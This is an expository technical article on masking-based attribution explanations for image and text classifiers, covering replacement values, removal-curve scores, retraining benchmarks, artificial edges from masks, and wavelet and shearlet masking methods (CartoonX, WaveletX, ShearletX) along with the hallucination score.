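# Masking artifacts and information-theoretic scores for attribution explanations

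## Mask explanations, missing features and information

A mask explanation is a selection of parts of an input that is claimed to be enough to preserve a classifier's prediction. If a classifier labels a photograph "goldfish", the selection might be one patch of orange pixels. If it labels a film review negative, the selection might be a handful of words. Researchers turned to such explanations because people cannot read from a neural network's learned weights why it gave an input a particular label. A masking method hides part of the input, runs the classifier again and records how much the output changes. In its simplest form, this needs only the network's inputs and outputs. The procedure resembles an experiment, but an image classifier has no input value that means "this pixel is absent".

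### From a ranking to a mask

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a probability for each class. An explanation concerns one input and one class, normally the class with the highest probability, and f(x) denotes the probability of that class. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) specifies that the class stays fixed when the input changes. If half the goldfish disappears from an image and "carrot" becomes the most likely label, f still gives the probability of "goldfish".

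An attribution method gives each of the d features a number for its importance to that one prediction. Many methods compute the numbers from the network's gradients, that is, from how fast f changes when a pixel changes slightly. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used masking alone. Their procedure multiplies the image by many random masks M, entry by entry (the symbol for this is ⊙), and records f each time. The importance of pixel i is the average of f over the masks that kept it:

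importance(i) = E[ f(x⊙M) | M(i) = 1 ]

Any list of importance numbers can be turned into a mask by setting m to 1 for the k features with the highest numbers and to 0 for the rest. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) models every attribution method this way, as a rule that returns one binary mask for each k. The mask depends only on the order of the numbers, and k has to be chosen separately. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, sets k for each dataset to the average number of words that human annotators marked as support for the label.

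A method can also search for the mask directly, without first producing a ranking. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) describes two such searches. The "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that keeps the class score high, and the "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score fall sharply. Both use gradient descent to optimize the sum of a penalty on the region's size and a term for the class score. The mask values range from 0 to 1, so a pixel can be partly hidden.

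### The replacement

With a mask m and a list of replacement values u, the masked input is

x⊙m + (1−m)⊙u

Suppose an image has four grey pixels, x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4), with importance numbers (0.5, 0.1, 0.3, −0.2). For k = 2, the mask is m = (1, 0, 1, 0), which keeps the first and third pixels. Replacing the other two with mid-grey gives the classifier f the input (0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5), while replacing them with black gives it (0.9, 0, 0.7, 0). f may give different outputs for these two images, even though the mask and the pixels it keeps are the same.

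An image network cannot leave u out, because it multiplies every pixel by learned weights. Every position therefore has to hold a number, and any number there is a colour. By contrast, a text classifier that accepts sentences of any length will also accept a sentence with words cut out, though the result may be unlike anything a person would write. For images, the usual replacements are a constant (black, grey or the average colour), random noise, a blurred copy of the picture, or an estimate from neighbouring pixels. Fong and Vedaldi tried the first three as rough stand-ins for the more natural image changes they would have preferred.

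The choice of reference input can change the explanation even when the model is trivial. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) applies Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up the gradient along the straight line from a reference input to the real one, to the product of two features, f = x₁·x₂, at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, each feature receives ½. With (1, 0), the first receives 0 and the second receives 1. The effect is easier to see with masking, where replacing the first feature with 1 leaves the input unchanged. Both attributions are correct relative to their references, so a heatmap printed without its reference is incomplete.

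Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to define a model's output when only some features are present. The first, which takes the least computation, fills in the missing features from one fixed reference, as in the formula above. The second averages f over many references drawn from a distribution. The third, the most demanding, averages f over inputs that occur together with the visible features. This keeps the filled-in images realistic but requires a model of how pixels depend on one another. Averaging over references drawn from the data generally gives the same result as this conditional average only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

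### Removal curves and single scores

One can judge a ranking by removing features step by step, either most relevant first (MoRF) or least relevant first (LeRF), and plotting f against the fraction removed. A good ranking makes f fall early under MoRF and stay high for as long as possible under LeRF. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced this kind of test for image heatmaps, perturbing image regions in ranked order.

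Petsiuk and colleagues call the MoRF version deletion and score it by the area under the curve, where lower is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) reports a deletion area of 0.27 for a picture of an albatross and interprets it as roughly the share of pixels that must be removed before the classifier completely fails to recognize the bird. This interpretation is exact only if the curve stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. In general, the area is the average of f over the whole removal, so a classifier with low initial confidence would have a low area under almost any ranking.

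Insertion instead starts from an empty canvas, adds pixels from most to least important, and treats a larger area under the curve as better. If the canvas is the same as the replacement used for removed pixels in LeRF, the insertion curve is the LeRF curve read from right to left, because removing all but the k most relevant pixels produces the same image as adding those k pixels to the canvas. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that one pair of metrics can be transformed into the other, so it reports only MoRF and LeRF.

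The canvas often differs between the two tests. Petsiuk and colleagues insert into a blurred copy because an oval region pasted onto a flat canvas may push the classifier towards "balloon". They delete to a constant grey level rather than a blur because a good classifier fills in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so the score hardly changes. Both reasons are sensible, but they also show that the replacement affects the score that is supposed to measure the ranking.

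DeYoung and colleagues use two scores that look at a single mask. Let r be the selected words:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

Despite the name, a good explanation has a *low* sufficiency score, because the selected words alone should reproduce nearly all of the original probability. Its comprehensiveness score should be high. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative, 0.88 when it receives only the word "terrible", and 0.87 when it receives everything except that word, because the review also contains "awful". Sufficiency is 0.02, which is excellent, but comprehensiveness is only 0.03, which is poor, because the explanation includes enough of the evidence to support the prediction but not all of it. Sufficiency is the gap between f(x) and the LeRF curve at the point where only r remains, and comprehensiveness is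 the gap between f(x) and the MoRF curve at the point where r has been removed.

DeYoung and colleagues also average both scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so that the results don't depend on a single k. On film reviews, LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency. Random rankings scored 0.058 and 0.330. This random baseline is needed because the scores depend on the classifier as well as on the explanation. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, where the classifier itself was poor, several sufficiency scores were negative because f was higher on the fragment than on the whole document.

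### Retraining

All of these scores come from running masked inputs through a classifier trained on whole ones. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the test cannot show whether accuracy falls because information was lost or because the input is unfamiliar. In their alternative, ROAR (remove and retrain), an attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The benchmark replaces the top 10% with the average colour, trains new classifiers from scratch on the altered images, and measures their accuracy on the altered test set. It then repeats this at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Accuracy should fall faster when the ranking is better.

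In the control experiment, a ResNet-50 network reached 76.68% accuracy on clean images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but only 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were replaced at random. Networks trained on images altered this way still reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information about the class, but the original network could not use it in that form.

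The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes ROAR as widely adopted but reports that its scores have a persistent bias connected with blurriness. Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge the limitation that the classifier that produces the score is not the one the attribution method explained.

### Entropy and mutual information

"Information about the class" has an exact meaning. The entropy of the class C is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

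H(C) = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

For two equally likely classes H(C) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. The conditional entropy H(C|X) is the uncertainty that remains on average once X is known. The mutual information is the difference between them:

I(X;C) = H(C) − H(C|X)

Let X be a feature that agrees with the class 90% of the time, whichever class it is. Once X is known, the two classes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits. Knowing X therefore removes 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The best classifier that uses only X predicts the class X indicates and is right 90% of the time.

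Mutual information bounds the accuracy of the best possible classifier but does not determine it, so 0.531 bits does not always mean 90%. Rong and colleagues restate known bounds for two equally likely classes. If I is the mutual information, the best attainable accuracy lies between (I + 1)/2 and the accuracy a ≥ ½ whose binary entropy equals 1 − I. For 0.531 bits, the range is about 76.6% to 90%. The low end occurs when a feature reveals the class with certainty in 53.1% of cases and is blank in the others. It removes 0.531 bits of uncertainty on average, as before, but a classifier has to guess on the blanks and is right in 0.531 + 0.469/2, or about 76.6%, of cases. A trained network may do worse than the best possible classifier.

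Bits also do not add up feature by feature. Two identical copies of the 90% feature carry 0.531 bits each, but still only 0.531 bits together. The information a mask keeps therefore belongs to the whole set of visible features, and no list of per-pixel numbers can express it in full. Nobody computes this information exactly for real images. Rong and colleagues say the direct calculation requires too much computation to be practical in high dimensions, and they use the accuracy of trained classifiers as a substitute.

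### Two meanings of "evidence"

A mask explanation is supposed to keep the evidence, which in the literature can mean either whatever moves this classifier's output on this input or whatever carries information about the class in the data, whether or not the classifier uses it. Samek and colleagues made nearly the same distinction in 2015, when they separated what made a trained network respond as it did to one image from which features matter on average across the training data. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on attributions that contrast two classes, applies the distinction to the scores, treating removal curves as a measurement of one particular model and ROAR as more of an indicator of which features are key in the dataset.

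The two senses differ when features duplicate one another. If pixel B is an exact copy of pixel A and the classifier uses only A, then masking B leaves f unchanged even though B contains the same information. If A is instead removed and the classifier is retrained, the new classifier learns to use B. Accuracy then stays the same, so A looks unimportant even though the original classifier used only A.

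Hooker and colleagues compared feature removal with and without retraining on generated data with 16 features. Four features contain a weak signal that determines the label, the other twelve contain no signal, and all 16 share the same strong noise. They removed the twelve uninformative features first, which should be the worst possible ranking. The original model's accuracy dropped quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy until those twelve, 75% of the features, were gone and the informative four began to be removed. Hooker and colleagues take this as proof that the test without retraining made a worthless ranking look good.

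Another interpretation is that both test results were correct, one about the model and the other about the data. The original model was a least-squares fit, which gives the twelve features non-zero weights because they measure the common noise and the model can use them to subtract it from the four features that matter. The original model therefore did depend on the twelve. A retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four features with one another, so it does not need the other twelve.

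Agreement with human judgement is another measure, and it coincides with neither of the others. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses the road to recognise a car. An explanation that highlights the road is then correct, but a comparison with a box drawn around the car would mark it as wrong. In the film reviews used by DeYoung and colleagues, attention weights, which the network itself assigns to words, agreed better than LIME with the passages that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking agreement) but scored lower on comprehensiveness (0.129 against 0.187).

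Whichever sense of evidence a test uses, its result can also reflect masking artifacts, which are effects of the masking itself rather than of the evidence kept or removed. The border between visible pixels and their replacements can add artificial edges that the classifier responds to. The replacement values can push the input outside the distribution of the classifier's training data, and the resulting systematic shift in predictions, which is not caused by lost information, is called missingness bias. The shape of the mask can also differ between classes. Class information leakage occurs when an evaluating model infers the label from that shape, which changes the benchmark result.

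## Artifacts defined as edges that masking adds

Artificial edges became a known problem once researchers let an optimizer choose the mask. With x(m) for the image under the mask m, and ‖·‖₁ for the sum of absolute values, the preservation game of Fong and Vedaldi is to minimize

λ‖m‖₁ − f(x(m))

and the deletion game is to minimize

λ‖1−m‖₁ + f(x(m)).

The weight λ sets the penalty for each visible pixel in the preservation game and for each hidden pixel in the deletion game. Neither formula requires the mask to match an object or a region. For a 224×224 image, the optimizer can adjust about 50,000 mask values, and it adjusts them by following the network's gradient. Researchers construct adversarial examples, inputs with small deliberate changes that cause a misclassification, in much the same way.

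Fong and Vedaldi found that the deletion game often ended in such patterns. In one photograph, the optimized mask left a cup in place but drew structured swirls along its rim, and the network no longer recognized the picture. In another, the mask left visible the pole it should have hidden and added sharp shapes to the sky. Replacing pixels with noise or a constant colour produced these patterns more easily than blurring them, because noise and constant colour allow sharp colour contrasts.

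The preservation game has the same weakness. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) optimized an unconstrained pixel mask to keep the label "barn" on a photograph of a barn, and the mask created an artificial barn in the picture. This is more of a problem in the preservation game because the high class probability after masking is supposed to prove that the visible pixels were enough, but it came partly from lines that were not in the photograph.

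### Smooth masks and their cost

Fong and Vedaldi's remedy was to forbid detailed masks. Their optimizer works on a coarse grid of 28×28 values, which the method enlarges eightfold and blurs. It also shifts the image at random by up to three pixels during the search, so that a pattern which works only in one exact alignment gains nothing. Finally, a new term in the objective penalizes differences between neighbouring mask values:

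λ₂ Σ |∇m|³

The exponent of 3 makes the penalty larger for a sharp border than for a gradual one. A mask that drops from 1 to 0 in a single step has a penalty of 1³ = 1, while one that drops in ten steps of 0.1 has a penalty of 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01, a hundred times smaller.

To check that the resulting masks did not depend on artifacts, Fong and Vedaldi blurred them further, thresholded them into binary masks, and applied these to 5,000 ImageNet images with all three kinds of replacement. The class score fell quickly each time. The result for blur is the most convincing, because combining a binary mask with a constant colour creates a hard border again, which could cause part of the fall.

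A 2019 successor by Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi lets the user fix the visible area, for example at 5%, 10% or 20% of the picture, and builds smoothness into the family of masks it searches. Kolek and colleagues object that its masks are extremely smooth. In the 2017 method, each value on a 28×28 grid controls a block of at least 8×8 pixels, so a mask cannot keep a twig three pixels wide and hide the leaves on either side. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that this method gave no clear heatmap for very small objects, and they blamed the size and smoothness penalties.

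The loss is largest where the pattern the classifier uses overlaps with one it ignores. Kolek and colleagues give the example of a picture of a child playing a harp, correctly labelled "harp". A smooth mask around the harp includes the child, who is visible through the strings, so it does not show whether the classifier needed a player to recognize the instrument. Their own method kept the harp without the child, which suggests that the classifier did not need the player.

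### Edges as a wavefront set

Fong and Vedaldi defined artifacts as inputs that make a network respond in unexpected ways and that almost never occur in its normal operation. This definition depends on the distribution of natural images, which has no known formula. Kolek and colleagues instead compared the image before and after masking, and defined an explanation artifact as an artificial edge that is present only after masking. Their definition is easier to check because it does not refer to the network. It is also narrower, since a false colour or a soft blob could mislead a classifier without adding an edge.

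To prove results about edges in continuous images, Kolek and colleagues describe them with the wavefront set, the set of all pairs of a point and a direction at which the image is not smooth. *Extracting Hadamard Coefficients from Green's Operators* (2023) traces it to Lars Hörmander. Brouder, Dang and Hélein warn in *A smooth introduction to the wavefront set* (2014) that its standard definition "is not easy to grasp", but the idea behind it is fairly simple. One can cut out a small patch of the image with a soft-edged window and write the patch as a sum of waves. A smooth patch needs hardly any high-frequency waves, while a patch with an edge needs waves of every frequency, but only those that rise and fall across the edge. The image is therefore not smooth in the direction of these waves.

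Formally, let p be a point and θ a direction. The pair (p, θ) is regular if there are a smooth window φ, equal to 1 near p and to 0 farther away, and a cone V of directions around θ, such that for every N some constant C_N satisfies

|F[φx](ξ)| ≤ C_N (1 + |ξ|)^(−N) for all frequencies ξ with direction in V.

Here F is the Fourier transform, which gives the amplitude of each wave, and |ξ| is the wave's frequency. The wavefront set WF(x) consists of all the pairs that are not regular. Across a jump in brightness, the amplitudes shrink only like 1/|ξ|. The inequality can then hold for N = 1 but fails for N = 2, because 1/|ξ| eventually exceeds C/|ξ|² for any constant C. In a smooth patch, the inequality holds for every N.

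Kutyniok and Labate work out the wavefront sets of some simple images in *Resolution of the Wavefront Set using Continuous Shearlets*. For a white disc on black, the wavefront set contains every point of the circle, each paired with the direction perpendicular to the edge. A straight line has the same direction at every point, and an isolated bright point has every direction. Kolek and colleagues note that for images that are smooth apart from jumps along smooth curves, the wavefront set is exactly the set of edges with their orientations. It contains no information about contrast, so it includes a jump from 0 to 0.001 in the same way as a jump from 0 to 1.

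A uniformly grey image, with the value 0.5 everywhere, has no edges, so its wavefront set is empty. A hard mask that keeps a disc in the middle and replaces the rest with black produces a grey disc on a black ground. The wavefront set is now the whole circle around the disc, and the mask added all of it. In general, the brightness at a hard border jumps from the image's value to the replacement's. Using an average colour therefore makes the artificial edge fainter than black does, but removes it only where the two values are equal.

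A smooth mask cannot add edges to an image. Grohs (2009), in *Continuous Shearlet Frames and Resolution of the Wavefront Set*, proves that if a pair is regular for an image, it stays regular when the image is multiplied by a smooth function. Multiplying an image by a mask blends neighbouring frequencies in the image's Fourier transform. A smooth mask effectively blends only frequencies that are close together, so amplitudes that decay quickly in one cone of directions still decay quickly in a slightly narrower cone. *Microlocal analysis and evolution equations* (2008) calls this property of leaving singularities where they are *microlocality*, and multiplication by a smooth function is one of its simplest examples.

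The guarantee extends to x⊙m + (1−m)⊙u only if the replacement u is itself free of new edges, which is true of a constant colour but not of noise. A mask can also be smooth in the mathematical sense and still fall from 1 to 0 within the width of two pixels, which on a screen looks no different from a hard edge. Fong and Vedaldi's coarse grid and penalty rule out such steep borders.

### Masks on wavelets and shearlets

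Kolek and colleagues wanted masks that could be detailed without adding edges, so they masked the coefficients of another representation of the image instead of its pixels.

A wavelet is a small localized oscillation. Its coefficient measures how strongly the image varies at that place and at that size, or scale. The oldest example, the Haar wavelet, turns the row of pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 into the pair averages 1.5 and 3.5 and the details −0.5 and −0.5, which are half the difference within each pair. Adding and subtracting the details from the averages restores the row exactly. The transform then repeats this on the averages to get coarser scales. On a two-dimensional image it yields horizontal, vertical and diagonal details at every scale, plus one very coarse version of the picture, with as many coefficients in total as there are pixels.

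*CartoonX*, the method of Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, puts the mask on these coefficients. With W for the wavelet transform, it minimizes

E[(f(x) − f(W⁻¹(m⊙Wx + (1−m)⊙u)))²] + λ‖m‖₁

The expectation is over random replacements u, drawn from Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread as the image's own coefficients at each scale. The squared difference is one of several distance measures that gave nearly the same explanations. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues compare the method to image compression, except that CartoonX keeps the coefficients that contribute most to the classifier's output rather than to the picture. Because one coarse wavelet covers a large area and a sharp outline needs many fine ones, the search tends to leave unimportant regions blurred. In a photograph classified as "sports car", the car stayed detailed while some dogs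 and another vehicle became blurred.

These smears are hard to interpret, since a reader cannot tell whether a blurred area matters to the classifier or remains only because keeping it incurred little penalty. In the later paper, Kolek and colleagues introduced *WaveletX*, which adds a penalty on the smears. *ShearletX* uses the same objective with shearlets instead of wavelets.

Wavelets are about as long as they are wide, which suits isolated points better than lines. Shearlets are elongated. Starting from one function ψ, the shearlet at scale a, shear s and position t is

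ψ_{a,s,t}(p) = a^(−3/4) ψ(A⁻¹S⁻¹(p − t))

where A shrinks one axis by a and the other by √a, and S slants the result by s. At a = 0.01 a shearlet is about 0.01 wide and 0.1 long. At a = 0.0001 it is about 0.0001 wide and 0.01 long, so it becomes more needle-like as it gets finer. Covering an edge of length 1 takes roughly 100 square patches of width 0.01, but only about 10 shearlets of the same width that point along it.

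Let SH be the shearlet transform, which computes all these coefficients, and SH⁻¹ its inverse. ShearletX looks for the mask that maximizes

E[f(SH⁻¹(m⊙SH(x) + (1−m)⊙u))] − λ₁‖m‖₁ − λ₂‖SH⁻¹(m⊙SH(x))‖₁

The expectation is the average class probability when noise replaces the hidden coefficients. The program estimates it from 16 noise samples, drawn uniformly within one standard deviation of the mean of the image's coefficients at the same scale and shear. Kolek and colleagues chose noise over a network that fills in plausible content, which could restore a relevant part that the mask had removed.

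The λ₁ term penalizes every coefficient kept. This limits the number of shearlets in the explanation, but a few coarse ones can still fill the image with blur.

The λ₂ term adds up the absolute pixel values of the explanation, so it penalizes any area that remains visible, including smooth areas. A smooth area stays in the explanation only if the class probability depends on it. When 0 stands for black, the penalty depends on brightness as well as area, so a white wall adds more to it than a dark wall of the same size.

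The user sees the explanation SH⁻¹(m⊙SH(x)), without noise. Its colours may differ from the photograph's if the original colour did not affect the classification. CartoonX penalizes any change in the class probability, but the ShearletX objective rewards a probability above the original one, so the search may favour masks that exaggerate the evidence as well as preserve it.

The digital transform produces 49 coefficients for each pixel and colour channel. For a 256×256 image, with one mask shared by the three channels, the optimizer sets about 3.2 million values, compared with 65,536 for a pixel or wavelet mask. An explanation took 54 seconds on average for a small network, compared with 8 seconds for WaveletX and 12 seconds for the smooth pixel mask of 2019.

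### The shearlet theorem and its proof

With more than three million free values and no smoothness constraint, one might expect ShearletX to draw artificial barns more easily than a pixel mask does. Kolek and colleagues argue that it cannot. If x is a continuous image, m any bounded mask on its shearlet coefficients and x̂ the masked image SH⁻¹(m⊙SH(x)), their theorem is

WF(x̂) ⊂ WF(x)

so every edge in the explanation is an edge of the original, at the same place and with the same orientation.

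The proof relies on how fast the coefficients shrink as the scale a decreases. A shearlet has positive and negative lobes, whose contributions cancel on smooth parts of the image because the image is nearly flat over the small area a fine-scale shearlet covers. When the shearlet lies along an edge, the lobes fall on opposite sides and their contributions do not cancel. Kutyniok and Labate calculated both cases for the disc. The coefficients shrink like a^(3/4) when the shearlet is on the circle and has the matching orientation, and all other coefficients shrink faster than any power of a. At a = 0.0001, the edge coefficient is around 0.001, while a coefficient that shrinks like a⁵ is around 10⁻²⁰.

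They proved that a pair is regular exactly when the coefficients around it decay faster than every power of a, so this contrast identifies the wavefront set of any image. Their result applied to shearlets of a special form, and Grohs extended it to all smooth, rapidly decaying functions ψ with infinitely many vanishing moments, meaning that the integral of ψ against any polynomial across its narrow direction is zero.

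Kolek and colleagues argue that masking creates no edge at a pair that is regular in x. The coefficients of such a pair decay faster than every power of a. The mask multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, which cannot increase its magnitude, so the masked coefficients decay at least as fast. The pair is therefore also regular in x̂.

The proof sets SH(x̂) equal to m·SH(x), "by definition" and because the transform is invertible. But invertibility only means that one can recover an image from its coefficients. In a redundant system, with 49 coefficients per pixel value, most lists of coefficients do not belong to any image. Masking usually produces such a list, and the inverse transform then returns an image whose coefficients differ from the masked ones.

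A redundant system small enough to calculate by hand makes this visible. Describe a vector in the plane by its inner products with three unit vectors at angles of 120°:

v₁ = (0, 1), v₂ = (−0.866, −0.5), v₃ = (0.866, −0.5)

The inverse multiplies each coefficient by its vector, sums the results and scales the sum by ⅔. The vector (1, 0) has the coefficients 0, −0.866 and 0.866. Masking the third coefficient leaves 0, −0.866 and 0, which the inverse turns into (0.5, 0.289). The inner product of this vector with v₁ is 0.289, so the first coefficient is now nonzero, although it was zero before and the mask did not touch it. Masking can therefore make a coefficient larger in such a system, so the inequality at the centre of the published proof does not hold in general.

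The conclusion can probably still be proved for continuous shearlets, using two lemmas that Kutyniok and Labate use for a different purpose. The masked image is a sum of shearlets weighted by their masked coefficients, and one can study this sum directly without assuming anything about SH(x̂). By the first lemma, if the weights decay faster than every power of the scale a over a bounded range of positions and shears, the corresponding sum of shearlets is smooth. The weights need not be the transform of any image. The second lemma bounds the inner product of two shearlets, and the bound becomes tiny when they are far apart in position or shear compared with their size. For two shearlets of scale 0.0001 at a distance of 0.1, the bound contains the factor 101^(−K) for any chosen K, with a constant that depends on K.

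Shearlets near a regular pair therefore have rapidly decaying weights, with or without a bounded mask, and their sum is smooth. Distant shearlets have almost no effect at fine scales. These two estimates give WF(x̂) ⊂ WF(x) without the doubtful equation. Grohs's proof that rapid decay implies regularity supports the same repair, because its estimates use only the absolute size of the coefficients, which a mask with values up to 1 cannot increase. However, neither paper considers masks, so this result is an inference from their lemmas and not a published theorem.

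The shearlets in the software also fail the theorem's assumption of infinitely many vanishing moments, because a function that is zero outside a bounded region cannot have them unless it is zero everywhere. Grohs also has a version for finitely many moments, in which the Fourier inequality holds only up to some finite order N. Translating regularity into decay and back loses about 3.5 orders in his bounds. A jump has order 1, so the repaired theorem would exclude new jumps wherever the original is regular to an order above about 4.5. That covers the smooth parts of a picture, but not places where the original is already slightly rough.

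### The wavelet theorem

For WaveletX, Kolek and colleagues measure smoothness by Lipschitz regularity instead, because wavelet coefficients do not identify directions well enough to determine the wavefront set. An image is Lipschitz α near a point if polynomials approximate it there with an error of at most a constant times the distance from the point to the power α. A jump has α = 0. Kolek and colleagues call a point regular if α is at least 1 in its neighbourhood, and singular otherwise. A crease, where the brightness is continuous but its slope changes abruptly, therefore counts as regular, although the wavefront set would include it.

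They prove that a bounded mask on the wavelet coefficients cannot turn a regular point into a singular one. The proof again uses the decay of the coefficients. Where an image is Lipschitz α, its coefficients at scale 2^j are at most a constant times 2^(j(α+1)), and the converse also holds. The step that was a problem for shearlets is correct here because the wavelets form an orthonormal basis. Every list of coefficients with finite energy therefore belongs to exactly one image, so the coefficients of the masked image are the masked coefficients.

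The formal statement asks for an orthonormal basis of compactly supported wavelets and for nothing else. Haar wavelets meet both conditions, and for them the claim is false. Removing the finest details from the row 1, 2, 3, 4 leaves only the averages:

1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5

The original rises evenly in steps of 1. The masked row has one step of 2 in the middle, so an edge detector with a threshold of 1.5 would find an edge there but none in the original. The effect is worse for a continuous ramp, which has no jumps but becomes a staircase without its details below some scale.

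The error is near the end of the proof. After bounding the fine-scale part of the masked image, Kolek and colleagues conclude that the whole image is equally regular, arguing that only the coefficients at ever finer scales determine regularity. This is true if the coarse wavelets are smooth, but a single coarse Haar wavelet already contains jumps. If its neighbours and all the finer details are present, they cancel these jumps exactly, but masking disturbs the cancellation.

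Requiring wavelets smoother than Lipschitz 1 closes this gap. The Daubechies 3 wavelets that Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues chose for CartoonX meet this condition, though with an exponent only slightly above 1. The shearlet theorem does not have the gap, because the characterization it relies on already assumes a smooth ψ.

### What remains possible without new edges

Both theorems concern the explanation that the user sees, SH⁻¹(m⊙SH(x)) or its wavelet counterpart. Neither applies to the image that the classifier receives during the search, in which noise fills the hidden coefficients. At each scale, the noise has the average strength of the whole picture's coefficients. If a photograph shows a wire fence under a clear sky, the fence raises this average at fine scales, and the noise adds detail of comparable strength to the sky. The noise-filled image can then have edges where the photograph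 is smooth. Averaging over 16 draws prevents a mask from scoring well because of a single favorable noise pattern, but the classifier's response to noisy images still influences which coefficients the search keeps.

The theorems also describe a limit in which the scale shrinks to zero, but a digital image has a finest scale. Any grid of pixel values fits some smooth function, so whether a digital image contains an edge depends on a threshold for steepness. For example, if a mask keeps one fine wavelet from a gently shaded area, it leaves a bright lobe and a dark lobe a few pixels apart. With smooth wavelets, this is not an edge by the theorem's definition, but it may look like a faint short line on a screen. Kolek and colleagues acknowledge that their result is only approximate for real images, and they tested it by counting the artificial edges in explanations of 500 photographs.

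Defining artifacts as added edges has a more basic limit, which would remain even at infinite resolution. A mask that adds no edges can still remove some, and the remaining edges may form a figure that was not in the picture. For example, the digit 8 on a calculator's seven-segment display lights up every segment. Switching off the right segments produces any other digit, and every line in that digit was already part of the 8.

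Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues report something similar on photographs. A network had classified a dog on a leopard-patterned armchair as "Egyptian cat". The CartoonX explanation joined the dog's head to parts of the chair, which became the torso and legs of a cat. Another picture, of a man holding a dog, was misclassified as "diaper", and the explanation showed him holding what looked like a baby. They present these images as discoveries about the network, which may have combined the same pieces when it misclassified the pictures.

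The absence of new edges is not evidence for that interpretation, though it is plausible. The optimizer searched for a subset of the image that would keep "Egyptian cat" probable, and a cat-shaped subset would do that whether or not the network had relied on that shape in the full photograph. A comprehensiveness test, which removes the kept coefficients, would be more informative. If the probability of "Egyptian cat" stayed high without them, perhaps because of the leopard pattern on the rest of the chair, the cat could still be a product of the mask.

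## Counting added edges and scoring retained information

Kolek and colleagues counted the edges that a mask adds to a photograph of 256×256 pixels, because theorems about images of unlimited resolution do not determine that number. They called their measure the hallucination score. A blank explanation gets a perfect hallucination score because it has no edges, so they also proposed the conciseness-preciseness (CP) score, which is high when an explanation preserves the class probability while keeping little of the image.

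### The hallucination score

An edge detector takes an image and returns the set of pixels that lie on an edge. If E(x) is this set for the original image and E(x̂) is the set for the explanation, the hallucination score is

HS = |E(x̂) \ E(x)| / |E(x)|

The numerator counts the pixels that lie on an edge in the explanation but not in the original. A score of 0.2 means these artificial edge pixels amount to a fifth of the original's edge pixels. The score has no upper limit, because a mask can add more edges than the original had.

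For example, suppose the left three columns of a 6×6-pixel image are dark grey (0.2) and the right three are light grey (0.8). A simple detector marks a pixel when it differs by more than 0.4 from its neighbour to the right or below. In the original image, it marks the six pixels of the third column. A mask then keeps the top three rows and replaces the rest with black (0). The step from dark grey to black is only 0.2, but the step from light grey to black is 0.8, so the detector marks three new pixels along the bottom of the remaining light area. The hallucination score is 3/6 = 0.5. The mask also deleted half of the original edge, which doesn't affect the score.

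The score changes with the detector's threshold. At 0.1, the detector also marks the border below the dark area. One of the three pixels there was already on the original edge, so two more count as new and the score rises to 5/6 (0.83). At 0.7, the detector finds no edge in the original, and the formula divides by zero. The score also depends on the replacement value. With mid-grey instead of black and the threshold back at 0.4, the steps at the border are 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the score is 0.

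Kolek and colleagues used a shearlet-based edge detector, which they preferred to the older Canny detector because it extracted edges more reliably. However, a single shearlet left in a smooth area resembles a short, faint edge, and a shearlet-based detector may be unusually good at finding it. Repeating the count with a different type of detector would show whether the ranking of mask methods depends on the choice of detector.

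Another source of error is that the formula compares edges pixel by pixel. If masking moves an outline sideways by one pixel, every pixel of the moved outline counts as artificial, as if the mask had drawn a second object. Wavelet masks can cause such shifts. Take the row 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 from the example. Haar wavelets pair the third pixel with the fourth, so removing the finest details gives

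0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8

With a threshold of 0.25, the detector marks pixel 3 in the original row and pixels 2 and 4 in the masked row. Six identical rows therefore give 12 artificial edge pixels and 6 original ones, a score of 2, although the mask only softened a boundary. Widening the original edges by one pixel on each side before the subtraction would reduce the score to 0, but it would also exclude artificial lines right beside real ones from the count. Pixel masks don't move the visible pixels, so the error mainly raises the scores of wavelet and shearlet masks.

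Dividing by |E(x)| adjusts for how many edge pixels the image already has. An artificial outline of 500 pixels scores 0.5 in a seascape with 1,000 edge pixels and 0.05 in a forest scene with 10,000. This is reasonable for measuring what a viewer notices, since the outline stands out more against the sea. The score is less suitable for measuring the effect on the classifier, which doesn't appear in the formula. A few lines that complete the shape of a barn may change the class probability far more than scattered specks do, even if there are ten times as many specks.

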